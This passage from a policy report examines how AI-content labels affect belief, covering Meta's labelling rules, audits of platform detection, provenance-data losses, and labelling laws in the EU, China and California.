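The easiest remedy is to tell users how the labels work and that they can be wrong. In their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told participants beforehand that unchecked headlines would carry no stamp. Even so, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said afterwards that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. The implied truth effect was still about a third as large as the warning effect, the same ratio as in the first experiment. But they also told participants that 75% of the headlines had been checked, which made the inference more reasonable.

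Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the platform labelled a picture if it "might be generated using AI". This wording is tentative and concerns only the picture's origin, yet the labels still affected participants' judgements of truth. Neither experiment included a group that saw the same labels without an explanation, so the explanations may have reduced this effect a little. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend telling users plainly that the label is not a sign of misinformation, and ask other researchers to test whether this prevents the side effects.

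A general warning about errors may also be hard to act on, because people who cannot recognise AI pictures have little chance of spotting the ones a platform missed. After the task, 72% of participants in the group with faulty labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, but so did 67.3% of those in the group where every label was correct.

### Labels on human-made posts

The "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a "Human-made" label might do the same for origin labels. If the platform in the example correctly put such a label on 60% of the human posts, the 384 posts left without any label would be about 21% AI-made and 12% false, almost the same as the whole feed. Readers could then infer almost nothing from a missing label, which is the aim. But 48 false posts would carry the "Human-made" label, which readers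 might mistake for a mark of quality.

"TRUE" stamps avoid that problem because fact-checkers apply them only to true headlines. A "human-made" label is closer to YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which confirms where footage came from but not whether its description is accurate.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also argue for labelling human-made content. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-made faces that were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label. Some of the labels were wrong. Correct and incorrect labels both drew attention, and incorrect ones produced a stronger brain response of a kind associated with re-evaluating what one sees. This suggests that people process such labels, but not that the labels help them judge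 news. The researchers chose AI faces that most people already recognised as artificial, so participants may have noticed wrong labels more easily than they would in a feed.

Certifying some genuine content may make readers distrust genuine content that lacks a certificate. In the stamp experiment, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other true headlines had "TRUE" stamps. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends using provenance data to certify authentic photographs and documents, but warns that authentic media without such data could be discredited. A witness with an old phone, for example, may be unable to provide this data.

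### Credits that show how AI was used

A more ambitious remedy replaces the single label with a record of how the creator used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a system that lets creators attach their source images and prompts, explain why they used AI and mark the parts of a picture that it generated. Viewers see this information next to an automatic detector's result and the creator's history of disclosures, and they can blur the generated parts.

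Fifteen creators each uploaded three posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers each assessed nine of them. Viewers used the credits when judging whether to trust a post and said they became more aware of partial AI editing. Approving of a picture's credits did not consistently make them trust it more. This is encouraging, because a picture with honest credits can still have a false caption.

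The study was too small to measure changes in belief, and it did not test whether posts without credits gained credibility. Those posts might instead lose credibility if viewers came to expect credits from honest creators. The system also depends on voluntary disclosure, and someone spreading fake news has no reason to disclose truthfully.

More detailed labels may not change behaviour much either. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found more detailed labels on AI images more transparent, but the detail did not affect how they engaged with the images. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which detailed disclosures about AI in news led readers to check sources more often, but reduced their trust and their interest in subscribing.

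### Real evidence dismissed as AI

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject genuine evidence because they think AI made it. Someone caught on camera can exploit this by calling the recording a fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was synthetic. People who believed the image was AI-made, even when it was real, were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. Some of that gap may arise because people who already distrust an outlet are quicker to suspect its pictures. Labelling the AI image and crediting the real photograph modestly reduced the gap but did little to correct mistaken beliefs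 about where the image came from.

In principle, a missing label should make genuine evidence more credible, because it makes an AI origin less likely, while wrongly labelling that evidence as AI-generated should make it less credible. In an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, false labels reduced the credibility of an authentic political speech. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' own participants did not become significantly more sceptical of true claims when some human-made pictures were wrongly labelled, but each person saw only two such posts.

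They held a focus group before the survey, and the title of their paper comes from a participant who had just considered what would happen if platforms wrongly labelled historic photographs and people began to doubt events such as the Holocaust. In the 1,000-post example, about 14 true posts by people carry an AI label. Anyone embarrassed by one of these posts can point to the platform's label as proof that it is fake.

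## Meta's labelling rules and how platforms apply them

In May 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, began labelling posts "Made with AI". Some of these posts were photographs that people had only retouched, and photographers were among the first to find an AI label on their own genuine work. Meta has since renamed the label twice, and on 2 December 2026 it announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that it finds unlabelled. Its rules cover pictures, video and sound but not writing, although most experiments on whether people can tell AI content from human content used writing.

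### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

The policy grew out of a complaint about a Facebook video. In May 2023, a user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest that he was behaving inappropriately. Meta left it up, and the complaint reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because nobody had used AI to alter it, but recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

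At the time, Meta labelled posts in two ways. Its software looked for signals that many AI tools write into image files, and users had to disclose realistic video and audio themselves. Instagram's 2024 help page applied the disclosure rule to video altered with any digital tool, but exempted images. Read literally, the rule would have required whoever looped the Biden clip to label it "Made with AI", even though it wasn't.

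The image signals caused similar trouble for photographers, because editing software can add them after a small change, and Meta gives the example of a tool that uses AI to adjust a picture's size or colour. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Fast Company Middle East's *Meta's making a change to the way it labels AI* reports Meta's explanation that its software had sometimes flagged images that people had edited with AI but not made entirely with it. In September 2024 Meta announced that edited pictures would no longer carry the label on the post itself, and viewers would have to open a menu to find it. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) presents this as a concession to people who retouch real photos in Lightroom or Photoshop.

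Putting the label in a menu is fair to someone who used AI to brighten a grey sky, but it also hides the label when someone uses AI to add flames to a real photograph of a bridge.

Few viewers are likely to see details that take an extra tap on an AI label. Meta reported that during 29 days in October 2024, Facebook displayed AI labels more than 380 billion times and users clicked on or otherwise responded to them more than 26 million times, about once for every 15,000 displays. The rate on Instagram was slightly lower. People can read a label without clicking on it, so the visible labels may still have informed them.

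### A fake video of Haifa

The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) examines a more serious failure. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted an AI-made video of wrecked buildings, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. The systems queued it for outside fact-checkers, who had more posts than they could check and never reached it.

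At the time, Meta could automatically detect AI only in still images, so it required disclosure for video and audio but not for images. But a page faking live war footage would not disclose that the footage was fake.

Meta's staff could have added a stronger label than "AI info". Meta has a "High Risk" label for altered media particularly likely to deceive the public about something important, and a "High Risk AI" label for such media made with AI. The "High Risk AI" label resembles the combination of origin and warning that lowered belief most in Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment. But only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these labels, and they did not look at the video until the Board had chosen the case. They then decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board disagreed, and its own search found several versions, all unlabelled, still circulating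 on Meta's platforms weeks after the first post.

An investigation of the accounts behind the video finally led to its removal. The Board asked Meta who ran the page, and Meta then disabled three accounts for violations that included misrepresenting their identity and spam, which also took down the page and the video. This is only one case, but it suggests that rules against fake accounts can stop an organised deception, whereas a label would only have added a notice to the video.

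The Board asked Meta to invest in detecting AI video and audio, to apply the high-risk labels far more often, and to attach Content Credentials to the output of its own AI tools. It also criticised the penalties for failing to disclose AI use, which Meta's public rules mentioned but did not describe. Labels did not reduce a post's reach at the time, although people who tried to reshare a high-risk post might see a pop-up. Some Board members thought that was too weak and wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts. Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, criticises Meta more broadly for moving from removing false AI content to labelling it, which leaves more of the work to users.

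### The rules of 2 December 2026

Meta announced the current rules in *Evolving our approach to labeling AI-generated content*, a post on its blogs for Instagram and Facebook creators. The rules took effect immediately.

Meta now requires creators to label photorealistic images and video, and realistic-sounding audio, if they made them with AI and people could reasonably mistake them for the real thing. Still images are the new addition (EconoTimes, *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content*, 2026). Minor AI edits and obviously stylised material, such as cartoons, are exempt. The table applies these rules to invented posts about the Elm Street bridge, which is closed for repairs but still standing.

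| Post | Claim | Label required |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI picture of the bridge in ruins, captioned "Elm St bridge just collapsed" | False | Yes |
| Realistic AI picture of roadworks, with the correct closing dates | True | Yes |
| AI cartoon, captioned "Council has sold the bridge" | False | No |
| Real photograph of another bridge in ruins, captioned "Elm St bridge just collapsed" | False | No |
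| "BREAKING" text post written by a language model | False | No |

Meta relies partly on technical signals in the file to find undisclosed AI content. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) reports that these signals can include watermarks. Instagram may warn creators before they publish if it detects such signals. If a creator publishes without a label anyway and Meta detects realistic AI content, it notifies the creator and stops recommending the post. The post can then disappear from Instagram's Explore section, suggested Reels and feed recommendations, so it may reach only the account's existing followers.

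The creator can regain eligibility for recommendations by adding the label or winning a review. Meta says that a label will not itself reduce a post's visibility (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts risk restrictions on everything they publish. On Facebook, these restrictions can apply to a whole profile or Page (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

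Meta also labels accounts. Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026 and said at first that it would not affect recommendations. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, Instagram later told accounts built around an AI-generated person to adopt a new label, "AI-generated profile", or lose recommendations. Facebook's version is "AI-generated Page". People who make posts with AI but appear as themselves don't need the account label.

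These penalties enforce only disclosure. Under the new rules, Meta can keep recommending the fake picture of the ruined bridge once its creator has labelled it, while the accurate post about roadworks loses recommendations if its creator forgets to label it. Other systems deal with false content. Outside the United States, a "false" rating from fact-checkers can reduce a post's reach. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checkers with Community Notes.

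Meta is also adding a notice for pictures taken with a camera, at first only those taken inside its own app. Like YouTube's version, the notice does not cover the caption's accuracy, so a real photograph of one ruined bridge captioned as another could qualify.

### Pictures are covered and text is not

Meta's reason for the change is close to the argument that people need labels because they cannot recognise AI content. Meta says in its post that AI content "looks and sounds real" and that people want to know how creators made it (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). The experiments on tweets, debate posts and news articles give this policy little support, because someone who can't recognise a chatbot's writing might still notice errors in an AI image, such as a hand with six fingers.

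In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Microsoft researchers analysed about 287,000 judgements from the company's online game *Real or Not*, in which more than 12,500 players saw a random mix of real and AI-generated images. Players were right 62% of the time. If they favoured neither answer, that corresponds to a d' of about 0.61, about twice the figure for the Georgetown debate posts but still low.

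Players did best with portraits and worst with natural and urban landscapes. That is worrying for news because pictures of bombed streets are urban landscapes. The players knew that some of the images were fake and had chosen to test themselves, so people scrolling past a picture may well do worse. The game tested still images, so its result may not carry over to video. Several commenters did point out that the Haifa video was AI-made, and the Board mentions the unrealistic white birds in it.

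The case for labelling realistic pictures therefore doesn't depend on the text experiments. Leaving text out is also reasonable, because a short post gives a detector little evidence. But readers' failure to recognise AI writing is not an argument for Meta's present labels, because they would not have appeared on any of the tweets in the Zurich experiment.

Other large platforms have similar rules. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and adds some labels itself when a file carries Content Credentials. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic video, but when it introduced the rule in 2024 it exempted the use of AI to write scripts. A presenter can therefore read out a fake news story written by a chatbot without having to disclose that AI wrote it. *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide from the marketing company Billo, describes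 a general shift that year from creator disclosure towards automatic detection, and X began testing automatic tags in November.

### How much AI content platforms label

Platforms publish the number of labels they have applied. TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion videos, according to the marketing company Make Influence, and Meta counted over 360 million labelled items on Facebook in those 29 days of 2024. These totals don't show how much AI content went unlabelled. To estimate that, someone has to post material they know is AI-made and check whether the platform labels it.

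Over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, reporters at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

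For a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator's reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

These percentages depend on which generators the auditor chose, because the outcome varied with the tool, the upload device and the platform, so they do not measure the share of all AI content that platforms label. Creators who voluntarily disclose AI use would raise that share. For deliberate deception, the true rate is probably lower than in the audits, because the auditor used mainstream tools whose makers have promised to mark their output, and a propagandist can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Both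 audits also came before the December rules, so they cannot show whether the threat of losing recommendations has had any effect.

People who work on the problem disagree about why the rates are so low. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the second audit confirmed that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. Claire Leibowicz of the non-profit Partnership on AI had responded to the first audit by asking companies to identify any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help. The failures with the companies' own generators favour Harris's view, because a company that controls both the tool and the platform doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt a standard.

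### Where provenance data are lost

Platforms find much of the AI content they label by reading its provenance data, which can be lost at several points between the generator and the viewer.

The AI generator may not attach provenance data in the first place. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that maintains the standard. If the data is attached, anyone with the file can remove it before posting, which the Oversight Board describes as easy.

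Labelling can also fail at upload. In 2025, the Washington Post posted an AI-made video with Content Credentials on several platforms. The Post found, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that no platform kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube displayed any notice, which viewers had to click to find in the video's description. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

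A platform may also fail to check for the kind of metadata a file contains. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says Meta AI marks its pictures with a property from the IPTC's metadata standard. Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-made in the March audit, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't check that property. Even when platforms read the data, they sometimes use it internally without showing it to users, Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator.

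Small losses at each of these points compound. Suppose five steps each succeed 80% of the time: the generator attaches the data, the data survive editing, they survive uploading, the platform reads them, and it displays a label. A viewer would then see a label on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of AI posts. That happens to match the first audit, though the real losses are certainly less even. Perfecting one step would raise the rate only to 41%.

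A reliable watermark would avoid some of these losses because it is embedded in the image and can survive when the metadata do not. But it works only if the generator adds it and the platform can read it. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 companies, found tools for six, and fooled all but one of the tools.

### When hiding AI use pays

The December rules are meant to make disclosure the safer choice, but whether they do depends on how often Meta catches people. Suppose that a label would cost a post a share L of its views because some viewers skip AI content. Without a label, the post risks losing the share R that comes from recommendations, with a probability p that Meta detects it. For a creator who cares only about views, hiding pays on a single post if

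L > p × R

Suppose half of a post's views come from recommendations and Meta detects 14% of undisclosed posts, the rate at which Instagram labelled images in the March audit. A creator who doesn't disclose then loses 7% of views on average, so disclosing would be worse for the creator if the label put off more than 7% of viewers. The actual loss may be smaller still, because a creator who gets caught can add the label and become eligible for recommendations again.

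The penalty for repeat offenders raises the risk for accounts that post AI content every day. At a detection rate of 14%, an account that published 20 such posts would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once if each post carried the same independent risk. But the risks are not independent. Someone whose tool leaves no signal may never get caught, while someone who uses a well-marked tool and forgets to tick the box may get caught every time. The rule therefore penalises careless creators much more than people who set out to deceive. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how many fake veterans and faith healers its platforms already host.

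Mistaken detections also do more harm now. In 2024, Meta labelled real photographs that it mistook for AI, but now those photographs can also lose most of their audience. Meta admits that its systems may make mistakes, and Hutchinson expects that stricter enforcement could produce more. A photographer can ask for a review, but during a breaking story the picture may no longer be newsworthy by the time anyone answers. Adding the AI label may be quicker, but it would mean falsely declaring that real evidence is AI-generated so that people see it.

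## Labelling duties in the European Union, China and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content both cover text, unlike Meta's labels. California's AI Transparency Act, like Meta's rules, covers only images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extended the California act to large online platforms and changed its starting dates.

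| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that make AI tools | Machine-readable mark | Visible label and metadata | Hidden mark, plus an optional visible label |
| People who publish | Visible label, if they act professionally | Must declare AI content | No duty |
| Platforms | No labelling duty in the AI Act, but very large ones must reduce risks | Must check files and add notices | Must read provenance data and show it to users |
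| Text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main exceptions | Standard editing, and text that a responsible person has reviewed | Users can ask for output without a visible label | AI tools with a million monthly users or fewer |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 for AI companies, 1 January 2027 for platforms |

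### Marks that AI companies add

The EU divides labelling duties between "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them professionally. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must give AI-generated text, images, audio and video a machine-readable mark, which need not be visible to readers. They must also make the content detectable as AI-generated.

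Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count spelling and grammar corrections as standard editing. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The LinkedIn posts that grew by 42% when a model "refined" them would probably have needed one.

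These duties began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July and gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. It did not postpone the duties of people who publish AI content.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the code generally calls for two kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and the code requires one only for texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Most social media posts are too short to need one.

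This limit is technically justified, because a short text has little room for a watermark's pattern. But it means the EU's machine-readable marks will do little to identify the kind of writing most of the experiments tested. The code would require a watermark in a 500-word news article but not in a tweet from the Zurich study.

Even where the code requires a mark, the technology has limits. The law requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and able to work across different companies' systems, as far as this is technically feasible, but IPTC says that no current technique meets all four criteria. Fact-checkers have had to try each AI company's detector separately, and the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors or show which one to use. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that there are no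 widely accepted tests of whether marks work, so companies will at first have to rely on their own.

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the part for AI providers. Signing is evidence that a company intends to comply, but doesn't show that it has done so. It is stronger evidence than the companies' earlier promises to label AI content, because the underlying duty is now law and authorities can check signatories against the code. The law also applies to providers of open-source systems, but someone who runs such a system at home may be able to switch off the watermark.

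China's Measures require more of AI companies. A company that offers a text generator must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point within the text, or display one beside it on the screen. It must also add metadata to files, including its own name or code and a reference number for the content. The company may provide a version without the visible notice if a user asks for one and it has explained the user's duty to label the content. It must then keep a record for at least six months.

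California's law applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A fake picture should therefore be traceable even if the user chooses not to label it visibly. These requirements don't cover text, so a fake news story written by a chatbot doesn't have to contain any disclosure.

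### The person who publishes

Whether a post carries a visible label usually depends on the person who publishes it. In the EU, deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. They must also disclose AI-made or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment and anything else that merits public debate, whether local or national. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, and a weather institute's AI-generated storm warning on social media. The model's accurate notice about the Elm Street bridge, from the first section, would need a label if the council published it without review, but the cousin's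 false rumour would not, because a person wrote it.

Private individuals are exempt, even when they post publicly. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission (2026) had said that someone who makes a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise council policy and shares it on social media should label it, because content that may affect public debate is not purely personal. The final version, published in July, dropped this example and exempted people who share deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity.

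The change spares ordinary people from a legal duty that few would have known about. It also leaves a large gap, since a hobbyist's deepfake can mislead just as many viewers as a professional's. The exemption doesn't cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity or acts for an organisation, so an influencer or a campaign worker must still label their deepfakes. But viewers usually can't tell a private account from a professional one, so they don't know whether a missing label breaks the law.

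Under a second exception, publishers don't need to label text if someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says that the reviewer must at least check the facts, and that a quick look at the grammar is not enough. The exception no longer applies if the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the review. The publisher should also make public who is responsible and how to contact them. According to Freshfields, signatories of the code must document their review process but don't need to record each review.

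Because of this exception, the EU's text label indicates both that AI wrote or altered the text and that nobody has properly checked it. Suppose a country's news sites publish 1,000 AI-written articles. Editors review 800, and 2% of those contain a serious falsehood, compared with 15% of the 200 that nobody reviews. If every publisher obeyed the law, the labelled articles would be more than seven times as likely to contain a serious falsehood as the unlabelled AI-written ones. If all 1,000 were labelled, readers could not use the label to tell the two groups apart.

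Readers would have to know about the exception to benefit from it, and a bare "AI" icon doesn't explain it. The code provides one icon for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that leads to further details. None of these descriptions indicates that nobody checked the facts. "AI wrote this and no editor checked it" would be clearer and give readers a sounder reason for doubt than AI authorship alone. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment suggests that readers care about this distinction, since the label had no detectable effect when they knew a journalist had been closely involved.

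China has no such exemption for private users or editors. Anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. This duty covers the private accounts that the EU rules leave out, but it also applies to someone who asks a chatbot to write a harmless post about a holiday. The Measures also ban people from maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools for doing so.

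California's AI Transparency Act puts no duty on the person who posts. An older state law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use an automated account to influence a vote while deliberately misleading others both about its being automated and about the content of its messages. People who clearly disclose that the account is automated don't break this law. It doesn't apply to a person who copies text from a chatbot and posts it by hand.

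The EU has a similar rule for automated accounts. A company that provides an AI system must ensure that people who interact directly with it are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's examples of such systems include AI bots on social networks. Because the duty falls on the provider, it doesn't depend on whether the account's owner acts professionally.

### What platforms must do

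Article 50 does not require a platform to label what its users post. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The guidelines strongly encourage, but do not require, platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help users recognise AI content. A platform that offers its own image generator has a provider's duties for that tool.

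A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Platforms have some freedom to choose how they reduce them. Prighter's *Mitigation of risks*, which reproduces Article 35 of the Act, lists measures that they "may" take, such as marking deceptive images, audio and video prominently. The list doesn't include marking deceptive text, but it doesn't prevent platforms from doing so.

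Several of the other measures suit false text better than an origin label does. In its election guidelines, the European Commission (2024) recommends that very large platforms show users official information about how and where to vote. It also recommends fact-checkers' labels on disinformation, clear marks on the accounts of electoral authorities, and limits on how far recommendation systems spread deceptive AI content. All of these except the limits on AI content work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the falsehood.

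China gives platforms the most detailed labelling duty of the three. A platform must check the metadata of the files that users upload and then add one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| Metadata says that AI generated the content | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

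This has an advantage over a single "AI" label because it shows how good the evidence is. A photographer whose real picture gets a "suspected" notice still has a grievance, but the platform has not declared the picture fake. The middle category is odd, though, because people who admit to using AI usually know that they did, yet their content is labelled only as something that "may" be AI-generated.

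WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu announced labelling features as the Measures took effect. Finding out how much AI content they label would require an audit like Indicator's, using Chinese AI tools.

California's amendment applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027 they must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They must not knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. This addresses the failure that the Washington Post found in its 2025 test. Unlike China's rules, the amendment doesn't require platforms to look for AI content that carries no provenance data.

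From 2028, makers of cameras and phones sold in California must also give users the option of recording provenance data in what they capture. Over time this could help people show that a photograph is genuine.

### A false polling date

Suppose an anonymous account posts this chatbot-written message two days before a local election: "Reminder: Thursday's council vote has moved to next Tuesday because of the Elm Street bridge closure. Bring ID and tell your neighbours." The vote has not moved. The post resembles the false report about Vauxhall that Williams and colleagues used, and it could mislead voters within an afternoon.

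| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Need not watermark so short a text if it follows the code | Must show a visible notice with the text | No duty |
| Account holder | Must label the post if acting professionally | Must declare that AI wrote it | No duty, unless the account is a bot |
| Platform | No duty to label, but a very large one must reduce risks to elections | Must add a notice if it detects signs of AI | No provenance data to show |

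In the EU, whether an AI-written lie posted from an anonymous account needs a label depends on who is behind the account. A private person who posts it as a prank has no duty to label it. A campaign consultant who posts it for a client must label it, because it informs the public about a democratic process. The consultant could hardly rely on the exception for reviewed text, because a genuine review would have found the error and an anonymous account doesn't name anyone who takes editorial responsibility.

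The consultant would almost certainly not comply, because the label would make the post less believable and serve as evidence against its author. To impose a fine, an authority would first have to find the person behind the account and then show that AI wrote 22 words with no watermark. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A consultancy with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €30,000.

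In China, voters directly elect the members of local people's congresses, so a similar lie is possible there. The account holder must declare the AI text, whether or not the account is private. A liar would leave out the chatbot's visible notice when copying the text, and pasted text has no file metadata for the platform to check. The platform would then have to rely on detection, which by the earlier estimate would miss most AI-written posts this short.

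China has another means of enforcement. Platforms must verify their users' real identities, so the authorities can find the owner of an account even if it is anonymous to readers. Police can also punish people for spreading rumours that disturb public order, whoever wrote them. Both measures are more likely than the labelling rule to deter people from lying, and both can also be used against people who criticise the government.

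California's AI Transparency Act would not require anyone to label the post. If the account were automated and hid this to influence the vote, its owner would break the state's bot law. Even after January 2027, the platform would have no provenance data to display, because a pasted sentence contains none.

AI companies and platforms are therefore the most likely to comply, because they are easy to identify and have money to lose, while a person who wants to deceive voters is the least likely. Only the duty under the Digital Services Act addresses the lie itself, and it favours providing correct information over adding an origin label. A panel showing the correct polling date to everyone in the area would help voters who had seen the false post, even if the platform never identified it.

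### Reasons for the laws and against them

The Commission's main argument for labelling is that people who know where content came from can make informed decisions about it. It also expects labels to reduce deception, manipulation and misinformation on a large scale. Its guidelines refer to users' growing difficulty in distinguishing "the origin and the truthfulness" of content. This treats two separate questions as one, and a label informs users only about the origin.

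Supporters have a better argument for machine-readable marks, which don't depend on the honesty of the person who posts because the AI company adds them automatically. They also let researchers and platforms trace a large campaign back to the tool that produced it. They work best for images, video and long articles from mainstream tools.

Critics of the EU rules object to their vagueness. Garina points out that the line between a deepfake and ordinary editing depends on the case, as does the right way to label satire and art. A cautious publisher may label too much and lose readers' trust, while a careless one can argue that its content didn't need a label. She also expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules. Only court cases and enforcement decisions can settle these questions, and the duties are four months old.

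Labelling duties also raise privacy concerns. The Commission says that marks should record how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. California bars the detection tools it requires from revealing personal provenance data. In China, metadata reference numbers, records of unlabelled output and real-name accounts could together make it easier to trace a text to its author. That would help investigators find dissidents as well as people who lie about elections.

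The strongest legal objection in the United States is that a labelling duty is compelled speech. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out as well as what to say. The objection applies even if the label is true. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers begin their appeals by telling potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities, even though the figure was accurate.

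Experiments on labels partly support this objection. AI labels slightly lower belief in true headlines, so requiring them by law would slightly burden accurate speech. A person with poor English who uses a chatbot to write to the local paper would have to attach a notice that makes readers doubt the letter. The state would need to show that the requirement has a benefit, and for text there is little evidence of one.

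Courts give governments more freedom to require factual statements in advertising than in other speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that a lawyer's advertisement mention costs that clients might have to pay. Courts might uphold a required label on an AI-written product review on that basis. Political posts are not advertising in this sense, and they receive the strongest First Amendment protection.

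A California case shows how a badly designed labelling rule can fail in court. A 2024 law, AB 2839, restricted deceptive election content made with AI and allowed satire only if it carried a label as large as the biggest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, sued. The label would have filled the screen in his video. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law.

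This objection is weaker against the AI Transparency Act because the Act doesn't require the person who posts to say anything. It requires AI companies to add hidden data to images, video and audio, and platforms to pass on existing data. The companies could still argue that the state is compelling them to speak, but a technical record of how a file was made has much less to do with political opinion than a notice on a voter's post does. Extending the Act to text, with a visible label that users had to apply, would remove that advantage.

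European law also protects freedom of expression, but it allows restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The exemptions for private users and reviewed text, and the lighter rule for satire, make the EU's duty easier to defend as proportionate but less useful against fake news.

A government doesn't need a labelling law to act against the false polling date. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Under such a ban, a prosecutor has to show that the date was wrong and that the author meant to deceive, but doesn't have to show whether a person or a chatbot wrote the post.
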